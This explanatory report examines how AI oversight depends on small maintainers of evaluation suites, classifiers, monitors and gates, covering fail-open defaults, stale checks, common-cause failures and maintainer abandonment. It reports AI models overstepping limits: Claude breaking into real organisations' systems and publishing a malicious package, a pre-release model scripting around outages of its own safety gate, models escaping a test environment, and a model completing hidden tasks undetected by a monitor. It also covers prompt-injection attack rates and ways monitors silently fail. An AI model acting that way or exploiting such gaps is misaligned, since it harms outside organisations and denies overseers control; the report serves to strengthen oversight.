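# How AI Oversight Depends on Small Suppliers of Monitoring and Evaluation Tools

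## What oversight tools do and who maintains them

Companies that build or use AI systems check them with software called oversight tools. Some of these tools put test questions to a model before its release and score the answers. Others monitor live traffic, block requests, keep records, or alert a person when something looks wrong.

The maintainers of oversight tools vary widely in size. A company with thousands of engineers may maintain one tool, while two people with a single grant maintain another. The tools need steady repair because the models, programming languages and computers around them keep changing. When the person who does the repairs leaves, or the company behind a tool closes or is sold, a check that others rely on can stop, or it can keep running while its results get worse. How much the reliability of AI oversight depends on these maintainers is determined by how often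 they run into trouble and how their users have prepared for it.

### One product, from first test to alert

Suppose an insurance company builds an assistant to answer customers' questions about claims, using Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic has published how it checks the model, and OpenAI has documented similar checks.

Testing comes first, and it uses evaluation suites, which are collections of tests with the code to run and score them. A suite runs on a version of the model and produces scores, usually with transcripts of what the model did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with looser safeguards) describes one suite that draws on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions from them, and a judge model scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

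People use such scores to decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Sometimes the suite itself can block a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before even internal use. Such a suite is a gate, an oversight tool that must approve a release, a request or an action before it goes ahead.

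Once the assistant is live, each customer's question passes through the insurer's gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the models they call. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source example. The gateway receives the question and the sending application's credentials, chooses a model, forwards the question and returns the answer. Its settings determine which models an application can reach and how much it can spend. A gateway commonly also stores the access keys for every model provider the company uses, so a fault in the gateway can do a lot of damage.

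At Anthropic's end, a classifier screens the question. It receives text, or readings from inside the model, and returns a judgement such as "harmless" or "probable cyberattack". The consequences of a flag vary by product. When Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt to Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, the prompt never reached that model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, while customers using the programming interface (API) got a refusal unless they had arranged a fallback. OpenAI's classifiers for Astra also check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. After a flag in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action. Through the API, the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

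Those classifiers control what gets through. A monitor inspects a system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags possible problems, and it can do this after the work is finished.

A log store keeps a searchable record of requests, answers, flags and actions. Investigators would have little to review without it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

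In the last step, the tool sends the flagged transcript to a person, who decides whether to stop the system, investigate further or dismiss the alert. The number of alerts can be manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of sessions, and that many of them came from OpenAI's own deliberate attacks on the system. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its staff dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and so left those environments in use longer than they should have.

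Maintenance alone does not make oversight reliable, because a well-maintained monitor can still miss things. In one test, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task without being detected by the stronger monitor the company had recently switched to. The model succeeded in 22% of trials with extended reasoning off and in 13.9% with it on.

### Libraries, services and maintainers

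Suppliers mainly deliver software as libraries or hosted services. A library is code that another program loads and runs on the user's own machines. A hosted service runs on the supplier's machines, and customers send it data over a network. If a supplier can no longer maintain its software, users can keep running the last version of a library for a while, but they lose a hosted service as soon as the supplier switches it off.

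Inspect, the evaluation framework that the British government's AI Security Institute created, is a library. According to its documentation, users install it from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and typically add another package for each provider whose models they want to test. Each of these packages is a dependency, which is software that another program needs to run. If the insurer's engineers build their tests on Inspect, Inspect is a direct dependency of those tests. Any software that Inspect itself needs is an indirect dependency, and the engineers may never have heard of it.

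Installing a package usually means running code that a stranger wrote. In one of the incidents that Anthropic uncovered, Claude mistook the real PyPI for part of a security exercise and published a malicious package there. In the roughly one hour it stayed up, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's malware scanner.

A maintainer has the authority and knowledge to fix a piece of software and release new versions. Contributors, a much larger group, only propose changes, which someone with release rights has to accept and publish. Promptfoo, a tool that tests AI applications by attacking them, had over 248 contributors when The Next Web wrote about it in *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. A tool with that many contributors can still have very few maintainers.

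An open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and pass on the code, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix it, and most such licences expressly exclude any warranty. Users can make a fork, a copy that they develop on their own, but forking can make results harder to compare. For example, Anthropic keeps what it calls a fork of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that condenses many benchmark results into one number per model. Because Anthropic includes internal results in its version, the scores are not directly comparable with those on Epoch's public leaderboard.

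### Kinds of owner

AI developers maintain tools for their own models and pay for them out of the general budget. They can also reassign staff quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Large vendors, such as the cloud companies, sell content filters and log storage among many other products. These vendors may drop a tool that earns too little, but they seldom lack the staff to maintain it.

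Start-ups depend on investment and sales, and many hope for a buyer. Nonprofits, such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, usually depend on grants and donations. Public bodies depend on budgets and political support. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, both writes tools and runs tests with them. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed as assistants inside a simulated AI company. Volunteers work for as long as they have time and interest.

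Tools move between these owners. Promptfoo began as one engineer's nights-and-weekends project, became a start-up and then passed to OpenAI. Anthropic handed development of Petri, a set of alignment tests, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders would regard the test results as neutral.

A very small supplier is a company, nonprofit or volunteer project whose work would stop if it lost one or two people, or one funder. The type of owner and the supplier's income are poor guides to this fragility. A start-up with millions in the bank counts as very small if only its founder understands the scoring code, while a nonprofit on a modest budget does not count if it has four funders and several engineers who can publish a release.

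### What developers build and what they take from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their testing and safeguards to show, in outline, who supplies what.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening live requests | Own classifiers and probes | Own classifiers |
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | Own monitors | Own monitors, which page staff |
| Alignment tests | Own tests; Petri (Meridian Labs) | Own suite |
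| Prompt-injection tests | Own tests; Shade (Gray Swan) | Own automated attacker; Gray Swan |
| Cybersecurity tests | Own suite; Irregular; UK AI Security Institute | Own suite; Irregular; UK AI Security Institute |
| Tests of autonomy and AI research skill | Own measures; METR | Own tests; METR (for GPT-5) |

Developers depend little on outside suppliers to screen and monitor live traffic. Google fits this pattern. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research behind the misuse probes that now run in the public versions of Google's Gemini model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so whoever builds one needs access to the model's internals, which developers have good reason not to give a supplier.

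In-house tools also break. Anthropic reports that, during an outage of one of its own gates, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages and saved it for reuse. Some gates fail open when they are down, letting work through unchecked, while others fail closed and stop it. Outages become more serious when an AI agent looks for a way past a closed gate.

Both developers and outside organizations test models. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and OpenAI describes independent assessments as a supplement to its own. If one outside tester disappeared, most of the tests would remain, but the loss would still matter because a developer cannot replace everything outside testers provide. Anthropic says it uses partners in cybersecurity tests because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and provide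 an independent assessment. A developer could not make its own assessment independent by hiring more staff.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly rely on external evaluations but often give evaluators limited access, information and time. METR, for example, had ten business days of API access to test Mythos 5.1. Having an outside evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee a thorough second check.

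Shade, an automated attacker that the company Gray Swan maintains, shows how much a test result can depend on a supplier's upkeep. It tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a file. In the coding tests that Anthropic reports, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and without extra safeguards, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which had a success rate of 90.93% on the same scenarios. For Fable 5.1 the rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, so Opus 5 went from the more resistant model to the less resistant one. Anthropic considers the new attacker much better placed than a real one would be, because Gray Swan trains it on the same scenarios it later attacks. Even so, a buyer who had kept the old version would have been wrong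 about which model was more resistant.

Gray Swan also found that some results in earlier system cards were mislabelled. A change in the default behaviour of Anthropic's API had switched reasoning on in runs that Gray Swan recorded as "without thinking". Gray Swan was still active and corrected the error, but an abandoned test would have kept producing mislabelled results.

The July incidents exposed a more serious dependence. All three involved test environments from the security company Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither company knew until Anthropic's review. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them after asking the testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and to monitor runs in real time.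 Anthropic concedes that its earlier security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

OpenAI uses the same outside testers. It has named both Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute in an account of third-party cybersecurity evaluations of its models, and Irregular published findings on OpenAI's flagship model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A problem at Irregular can therefore weaken the evidence about two competing companies' models.

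The insurer is in a weaker position than either developer. It receives Anthropic's screening as part of a hosted service and cannot inspect or repair it. Its gateway, log store and test tools also come from outside the company unless it writes them itself. Large firms often do not write their own. The Next Web reported that more than 30 Fortune 500 companies were running Promptfoo's commercial platform by mid-2025.

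Even when developers call a tool "in-house", the term may describe only its top layer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Inspect as the environment for one developer's cybersecurity tests, so tests the developer runs itself depend on a public body's library. System cards report results and name partners, but they do not inventory software. Outsiders cannot tell from them how many indirect dependencies a classifier that a developer calls its own has, or how many people maintain each one.

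## How a supplier's trouble becomes a failure of oversight

When a hosted tool stops responding, whether for an hour or because its supplier has closed, the software that relies on it must either let a request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Somebody chose between the two in advance, often by leaving a default setting unchanged. A tool that keeps running without maintenance doesn't trigger this setting. It can fall behind new models and attacks, or start returning wrong results, and still appear to work.

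### When traffic passes unchecked

Suppose the insurer lets its claims assistant look up policies and issue payments, and hires an outside company to monitor it. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building such agents, lets customers connect an outside monitor. Before the agent uses a tool, the monitor receives the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the proposed inputs and the agent's stated reason for choosing that tool. Microsoft gives the monitor one second to answer "allow" or "block". If the monitor answers late or returns an error, the agent goes ahead by default, though an administrator can choose to block it instead. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for one such monitor, describes the same time limit.

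If the monitor's supplier closed and switched off its servers, an insurer's assistant on the default setting would keep paying claims, at most about a second slower at each step. Microsoft suggests using the logs of the assistant's exchanges with the monitor to judge how well the monitor performs, so an administrator who reads them regularly might notice within days that the monitor had stopped responding.

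A failure is harder to notice in Microsoft's filter for harmful content in Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it, and the response carries the standard web code for success. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the developer can tell only from an error message in the part of the response that reports the filter's results. Code that doesn't check for this error treats an unfiltered answer like any other.

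Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, works in a similar way on the company's platform for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Other faults, such as a customer's screening template missing from the region, do stop the request and return an error. A customer who sees that error in a trial could easily conclude, wrongly, that any screening failure will stop the request.

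Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a normal answer with no sign of a block does not prove that any screening took place. It advises customers to log skipped and failed checks separately from clean results. An engineer who counts skipped and failed checks and sets an alert on the count will know of an outage within minutes. Without the alert, the first sign may be harm that the check should have prevented. Portal, a small open-source policy gate, fails closed for this reason. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics* describes a gate that fails open as "silently absent" and estimates that operators notice a fault in minutes instead of months when the gate fails closed.

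### When the product stops too

At 04:37 Pacific time on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models, and customers' requests began to return errors (Google Cloud, 2026). An automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes later, and by 06:35 they had reversed the change and restored service. Customers could see at once that something was wrong, but Google did not post a public notice until 08:12, more than an hour and a half after the fix.

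Finding the cause of an outage can take much longer than noticing it. Cloudflare, which routes and protects traffic for many websites, had a global failure on 18 November 2025. A database change had more than doubled the entries in a file used by its bot detector, and the newer version of Cloudflare's routing software crashed when it loaded the file. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers needed about two more hours to be confident that the file was the cause, partly because the errors came and went and looked like an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

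Both companies had engineers on duty. At a very small supplier, the alert may reach one person who is asleep or on holiday, and at a supplier that has shut down, it reaches nobody. The customer's product then stops working, which gives them a strong reason to remove the check that is blocking it. Failing closed ensures that somebody notices the problem, but they may switch the check off instead of repairing it.

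### The pull towards failing open

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, lets an operator require an outside program, called an admission webhook, to approve each change to the system. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines a setting, failurePolicy, that determines what happens if the webhook returns an error or takes too long. The default, "Fail", rejects the change, but the operator can choose "Ignore" to let it proceed. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds for the webhook unless the operator sets another limit between 1 and 30 seconds.

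Gatekeeper, a policy gate that the Open Policy Agent project builds on this mechanism, sets its main check to Ignore by default. Open Policy Agent's *Customizing Admission Behavior* calls the choice "a direct tradeoff between availability and enforcement" and explains that the project cannot know how reliably its users will run the software. A separate webhook, which guards the labels that exempt parts of a system from Gatekeeper's rules, is set to fail closed. Few requests pass through that webhook, so its downtime disrupts little.

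There are also commercial reasons to let requests through unchecked when a monitor fails. When a product stops working, its vendor loses sales, spends time on support and may owe contract penalties, all within hours. Unchecked requests usually cost the vendor nothing that day, and if they do harm, much of it may fall on someone else. The pressure is probably worst for small suppliers of monitors, which are more likely to have long outages and would suffer most from taking down a large customer's product.

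Cloudflare's response to its outages is an example of this reasoning. Its software now keeps the last working configuration if a new one is unreadable, which the company calls "fail stale". If no old configuration is available, the bot detector fails open, which the company considers "a much better outcome than downtime". It decides case by case for other products.

Google reached a similar conclusion after an outage on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control system, which checks that incoming requests are authorised and within quota, crashed worldwide after reading a policy with blank fields. In the incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces for customers of its checkout service, Google promises to redesign Service Control so that requests still go through when one of its checks fails.

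Failing open is often the right decision. If a filter for rude language breaks, refusing every customer with an urgent claim would do more harm than a few rude replies. The argument is much weaker for a gate on payments. Failing closed can also block the repair. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes a system that has lost all its machines. Adding a machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper needs a machine to run on. Recovery requires someone who knows how to delete the gate's configuration and has the authority to do it.

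A fail-stale design avoids some of this conflict. Lightspeed Systems, which sells web filtering, stores the latest policy on each device so that filtering continues when its servers are down. That works well for an outage of a few hours, but if the supplier has closed for good, the stored policy gets no more updates.

### When the check grows stale

Detectors become outdated at different speeds. Cloudflare regenerates its bot detector's file every five minutes because attackers change tactics quickly. AI monitors and tests usually change more slowly, but they also become outdated as attackers adapt. For example, Gray Swan's retrained attacker reversed the ranking of two Claude models.

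A gate can also become outdated without any change to its own code. Kubernetes' documentation describes a webhook whose rule covers only deployments (instructions to run a program) that users submit through an old version of the Kubernetes interface. Kubernetes removed that version in release 1.16. The webhook would still respond to requests, but Kubernetes doesn't send it deployments submitted through the current version. A monitor for AI agents could fail in the same way if a model provider introduced a new format for tool calls and nobody updated the monitor to read it.

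Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that even stable interfaces are likely to change and that webhooks written for earlier versions may behave unexpectedly after an upgrade. It recommends testing webhooks before each upgrade. An active maintainer does much of this work for all of a webhook's users. If the maintainer abandons the webhook, each user has to do the work separately, and many won't know they need to.

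Users get no alert when a check becomes stale. The service still responds on time and shows no downtime. It may raise fewer flags than before, which a manager could easily take as good news. To detect the problem, users have to run current examples of bad behaviour through the check and see what it misses. Those who do this monthly can expect to find the problem within about a month. Others may not find it until an incident leads to an investigation.

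### When the results are wrong

During Cloudflare's outage, customers still on its older routing software saw no error pages, but the faulty file made the bot detector give all their traffic a score of zero, which marked every visitor as a likely bot. Sites with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real people, while sites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

An error in that direction gets attention quickly because the people it blocks complain. If the detector had scored every bot as a person, the sites would have kept working and there would have been no blocked users to report the error. Cloudflare's email security product had a milder problem of this kind during the same outage. It lost access to one source of data on senders' reputations and became less accurate at detecting spam, but mail kept arriving. Cloudflare says it saw no critical effect on customers.

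Suppliers can cause the same uncertainty by improving a product. Google, for instance, retrained Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, without announcing the change. If a classifier starts allowing inputs it used to block, customers can't tell from the scores alone whether it has become more accurate or weaker. Evaluation suites have this problem too, since users can't tell whether a score is correct just by looking at it.

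The customer can best protect itself by running a fixed set of examples with known answers through the supplier's tool, on a schedule and after every update. If it does this daily, it will see a large shift in the results within a day. Detecting a small shift may take many examples, and the test will miss errors on kinds of input that the set doesn't contain.

### Counting the unchecked requests

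Suppose the insurer's assistant handles a million requests a day, and a request is checked only if three components all work: a connector in the gateway that sends the request out, a hosted classifier that scores it, and a rules service that turns the score into a decision. If each component is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are unrelated, the check is available about 98.5% of the time (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995). If the insurer fails open, about 14,900 requests a day go unchecked. If it fails closed, it refuses the same number, nearly all of them probably harmless.

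An uptime of 99.5% is realistic, since Lightspeed Systems promises customers at least that much, although it reports average monthly uptime of 99.9% for 2024. If each of the three components had 99.9% uptime, about 3,000 requests a day would go unchecked.

Daily averages don't show how outages are distributed. At 98.5% availability, the check is down for about five and a half days a year, and roughly 5.4 million requests go through without it, most of them on a few bad days. If a two-person supplier's service is down for two weeks, 14 million go through unchecked. These figures also leave out stale and faulty checks, because a service that answers every request wrongly still counts as 100% available.

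### Two monitors with one weakness

One remedy is to add a second monitor, so that a request goes unchecked only if both fail. If each monitor fails on 1% of requests and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%, or 100 requests in a million.

But some events disable both monitors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. It assumes that a fraction of each monitor's failures, written β, comes from causes that hit all the monitors together, while the rest are independent. If each monitor fails with probability *p*, the chance that two fail together is

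β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at 1% and β at a tenth, shared causes contribute 0.1% and independent failures 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent monitors. The next table gives the number of unchecked requests per million for other values of β, and for a third monitor exposed to the same shared causes.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two monitors | Three monitors |
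|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 2% | 296 | 201 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |

Once a tenth of failures have a common cause, a third monitor hardly helps. The insurer would do better to find out what the first two have in common. The figure of a tenth is an assumption for this example. A real value would have to come from records of monitors failing together, and a customer with two new tools from young companies won't have many such records.

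According to Open Policy Agent, running several copies of Gatekeeper protects against the loss of one, unless the copies share a machine, a network switch or a power supply. A backup can also share a software fault with the system it replaces. During the November outage, Cloudflare moved two of its services back to an earlier version of its routing software, which had the same fault with milder effects. In the June outage, some customers' monitoring failed along with the products it covered because both ran on Google Cloud. Google's status page was also down, which delayed the company's first notice by about an hour.

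Two AI monitors from different vendors may load the same open-source library to read a model's output. If a new release of that library drops part of each message, both monitors miss the same material. They may also call the same hosted model to judge that output, in which case they share its outages and probably many of its mistakes.

A shared maintainer can also cause monitors from two different vendors to fail together, although more slowly. If one person maintains a library that both monitors use and then leaves, both tools keep working at first but stop receiving fixes to that library, and the next change to a model or programming language may break them together. Even while that person is still maintaining the library, any misunderstanding they have of a model's output format goes into both products.

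### How much the other layers help

A sceptic could reply that no sensible company relies on only one or two monitors. The model is trained to refuse some requests, its developer screens traffic, the customer adds filters, and people review the logs. Microsoft describes the outside monitor in Copilot Studio as an "extra layer" on top of built-in protections. If four independent layers each miss a tenth of the bad requests, one in 10,000 gets past all of them. With three layers, one in 1,000 does, which is ten times worse but perhaps still tolerable.

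Sometimes one layer of checks does catch what another misses. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to let webhooks that edit requests fail open, and to have a separate check validate the final result. If the editing webhook goes down, requests that already comply still go through, and the second check can reject the others. Gatekeeper also audits the system for existing rule violations, so it can find most of those that got through during an outage.

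The audit cannot find deletions, because what was deleted is no longer there to inspect. Open Policy Agent therefore warns that the gate matters more for deletions than for other changes. Similarly, when an AI agent sends money or emails a customer's medical records, a log may show what happened, but a reviewer who reads it the next morning is too late to stop it.

A new safety layer can also replace an old one. Google's platform has its own safety filters, but it doesn't apply them when a customer attaches a Model Armor template to a request. If Model Armor is then unreachable, the request goes ahead without its screening, and the customer may have neither layer. Customers who instead set a project-wide minimum policy can run both layers, and the stricter result applies.

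Layers of oversight can also weaken each other through people's decisions. Each team can defend letting its check fail open, meaning that everything passes when the check is down, by saying that another check will catch any problems. If every team does this, a single cloud outage can make all the checks fail open at once.

Losing a tool need not cause a failure of oversight if another layer does the same job, acts before the harm is done and doesn't depend on the same supplier or software. An insurer can establish the first two points by testing its own system. To establish the third, it needs to know which libraries its vendors use and who maintains them, and the vendors may not know that themselves.

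## How few people maintain widely used software, and what happens when they leave

A customer that knows which open-source libraries its vendors use can estimate from public records how many people each library depends on. Open-source projects usually keep a history of every change, or commit, with the name and email address of the person who made it. Researchers use these histories to calculate a project's truck factor, also called the bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project without enough knowledge to continue.

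People worried about software depending on a few maintainers long before anyone measured that dependence. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1994 message to the mailing list of Python, then a young programming language. The sender had just left a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum, and wanted to know whether the language would survive without him.

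### Counting the people who know the code

To calculate a truck factor, Avelino and colleagues list a project's current source files, leaving out documentation and code copied from other projects. They merge accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Then, for each file, they give every developer who has changed it an authorship score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

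FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author, meaning somebody who could maintain the file today, if this score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

The algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have one, and the number of people removed is the truck factor. Suppose a small monitor has 100 files and one engineer is the only author of 55 of them. Without her, only 45 files have an author, so the truck factor is one, no matter how many people contributed to the rest.

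Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was one for 45 projects and two for another 42, so about 65% depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel had the highest truck factor, at 57.

They then asked the projects' developers whether the results were right, and got usable replies from 62 projects. Among the clear answers, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them, and most of those who disagreed said others could take over. The algorithm therefore seems better at finding who knows the code than at predicting what happens when they leave.

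A few of the projects had already lost their main author. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on Android phones, was almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it. Some problems in a library called Metrics went unresolved for a long time before another developer offered to take over. Homebrew-cask, which installs Mac applications, continued without trouble. One of its developers credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers.

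The formula gives a lot of credit for creating a file, even to someone who has since left. Suppose an engineer creates a file, makes five changes to it and leaves, and one successor does all the later work. The successor has to make 19 changes before the algorithm stops counting the departed engineer as an author. A project can therefore appear to have more people who know its code than it does.

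The algorithm also treats all files as equally important. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included its thousands of installation recipes, which many people had written. Without the recipes, its truck factor was two. The result could be similarly misleading for an evaluation suite if hundreds of people contribute tests but only two understand the code that runs and scores them.

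Some knowledge about a project isn't in its code. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that no automatic system can measure the loss of a project's institutional memory unless all of the project's communication is public. For an oversight tool, that memory might include why the team chose a particular threshold or which test results it no longer trusts.

The score is reliable only if people understand the code they submit, and AI-written code has recently made that less certain. A developer who submits a model's code after a quick look may know far less about it than the score implies. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-written code affects estimates of expertise and truck factors.

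### Larger counts

Researchers define the truck factor in different ways. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) assigns a value of one when a single author made 80% of a project's commits. Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, counts the fewest developers who together made half of a project's commits. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because whether a project counts as fragile can depend on the definition.

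Mockus calculated the measure for 189.9 million public projects and found that duplicate identities distort it, because many developers commit under several names or email addresses. When he treated each combination of name and address as a separate person, 90.15% of projects depended on one developer. After he merged the duplicates, the share rose to 96.48%, which means about 12 million projects that had seemed to depend on at least two people depended on one.

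The merging of duplicate identities found about 70% of the true matches in a set of pairs that people had checked by hand, and about 12% of the pairs it merged belonged to different people. The data cover public code of every kind, presumably including a huge number of personal experiments that nobody else uses, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about popular tools. The correction for duplicates matters more to a customer than that figure does, because two regular contributors listed for a tool may be the same person.

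Harvard researchers and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, have run a series of censuses of the open-source software that organisations use. Census II identified more than a thousand of the most widely deployed application libraries (Linux Foundation, 2022). The Linux Foundation's *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (2024) uses data from FOSSA, Snyk, Sonatype and Black Duck, four companies that scan their customers' software for open-source components. These scans cover private applications, which researchers can't see on GitHub.

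ADMIN Magazine's *Census III Report Details FOSS Health and Security Findings* reports the census's finding that only a handful of contributors still develop much of the most widely used open-source software. Wide commercial use evidently doesn't ensure that a project has enough maintainers. Wheeler (2024), who co-wrote the census, warns in *Now available* that it undercounts system packages because they often aren't part of an application. It probably also undercounts evaluation suites, because engineers run them alongside a product and don't ship them inside it.

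### The retirement of Ingress NGINX

Ingress NGINX is a gateway that passes requests from outside a Kubernetes system to the right program inside it. In early 2026, about half of cloud-native environments (systems built with tools like Kubernetes) relied on it, according to research by the monitoring company Datadog cited in Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026). For years, one or two people had maintained it.

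Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) explains that the maintainers of the Ingress NGINX gateway worked on it after hours and at weekends, and that in 2024 they announced plans to wind it down. In March 2025 a critical flaw became public that let attackers take over an entire Kubernetes cluster without logging in. That November, Kubernetes announced that it would retire the gateway in March 2026, giving users four months to move (Datadog Security Labs, *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement*, 2026).

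Ingress NGINX let users insert their own configuration instructions, a feature once considered helpful but later seen as a serious security flaw. In January 2026, the Kubernetes steering and security committees said that design decisions like this one had made it impossible to keep maintaining the tool, even if more resources became available. They added that the project had never received the contributors it needed, despite years of public appeals.

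After retirement, existing installations would keep routing traffic but would no longer get security fixes. The committees warned that users who didn't check might not know they were affected until an attacker got in, and published a command that administrators could run to find out. None of the alternatives was a drop-in replacement, so each user had to plan a migration.

In *ingress nginx retirement experience from end users* (2026), CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, collects accounts from companies that had to replace the gateway. One large technology company had used it for low-latency traffic and for connections in which both sides prove their identity. The lessons users drew included keeping some engineering capacity free for such events and evaluating a project's sub-projects separately. Kubernetes as a whole has a steering committee and a security committee, so a customer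 could easily have assumed that a component carrying its name had a comparable team.

This retirement was relatively orderly because users had a public explanation, a fixed date and a list of alternatives. A company that lost an AI gateway such as LiteLLM with less notice would have to do the same work in a hurry.

### Abandonment among popular packages

A project can survive losing its main developers. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023) cites an earlier study of popular GitHub projects, which found that 16% had lost their maintainers. Nobody took over in 59% of those cases, so about 9% of all the projects ended up with no maintainer.

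The most detailed study of what happens to users after maintainers leave is *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues. It covers npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The researchers started with more than a million packages and kept those with at least 10,000 downloads in at least one month between January 2015 and December 2020. They dropped packages that shared a repository with others or had too little activity for any decline to be visible. Maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the remaining 28,100 packages, or 15%, during the six years.

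A package counted as abandoned if it met either of two definitions:

- **Explicit notice:** the maintainers archived the repository on GitHub, added a "no maintenance intended" badge, or wrote near the top of the project's description that they no longer maintained it.
- **Inactivity:** after at least two years with ten or more recorded activities a year, such as commits and comments on reported problems, the contributors did nothing at all for two years.

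These definitions miss many cases. The inactivity rule requires two years of data on each side of the date of abandonment, so within a six-year window it can detect only packages that became inactive in the middle two years. It also misses projects that declined slowly, and a single commit restarts the two-year count. A maintainer who announced the end of a project only on a personal blog would not count as having given notice. Miller and colleagues accepted these gaps because they wanted to be confident that the cases they counted were real. Some packages later became active again, but excluding them didn't change the study's findings about how users respond.

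Abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) as those that survived, so a customer who chooses only well-known tools will still see some of them abandoned.

To estimate how many projects were affected, the researchers randomly sampled 60,000 of the about two million GitHub projects that had ever used one of the abandoned packages. In the sample, 2,288 projects depended directly on a package when it was abandoned and were still active afterwards. This scales up to about 78,000 projects, or 19 per abandoned package. The estimate leaves out private software and projects that used an abandoned package only through another package.

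Only 419 of these 2,288 projects (18%) had removed the package by September 2023, at least two years and eight months after it was abandoned. Those that did took 13.5 months on average. For comparison, 17% of projects installed an ordinary update and 44% installed a security patch, excluding projects that would have received the new version automatically. No similar automatic step exists for replacing an abandoned package.

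Many of the affected projects were hobby projects or personal websites, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often projects reacted between those with contributors from companies and those without. Projects that already followed good practices, such as keeping other dependencies up to date, were more likely to remove an abandoned package.

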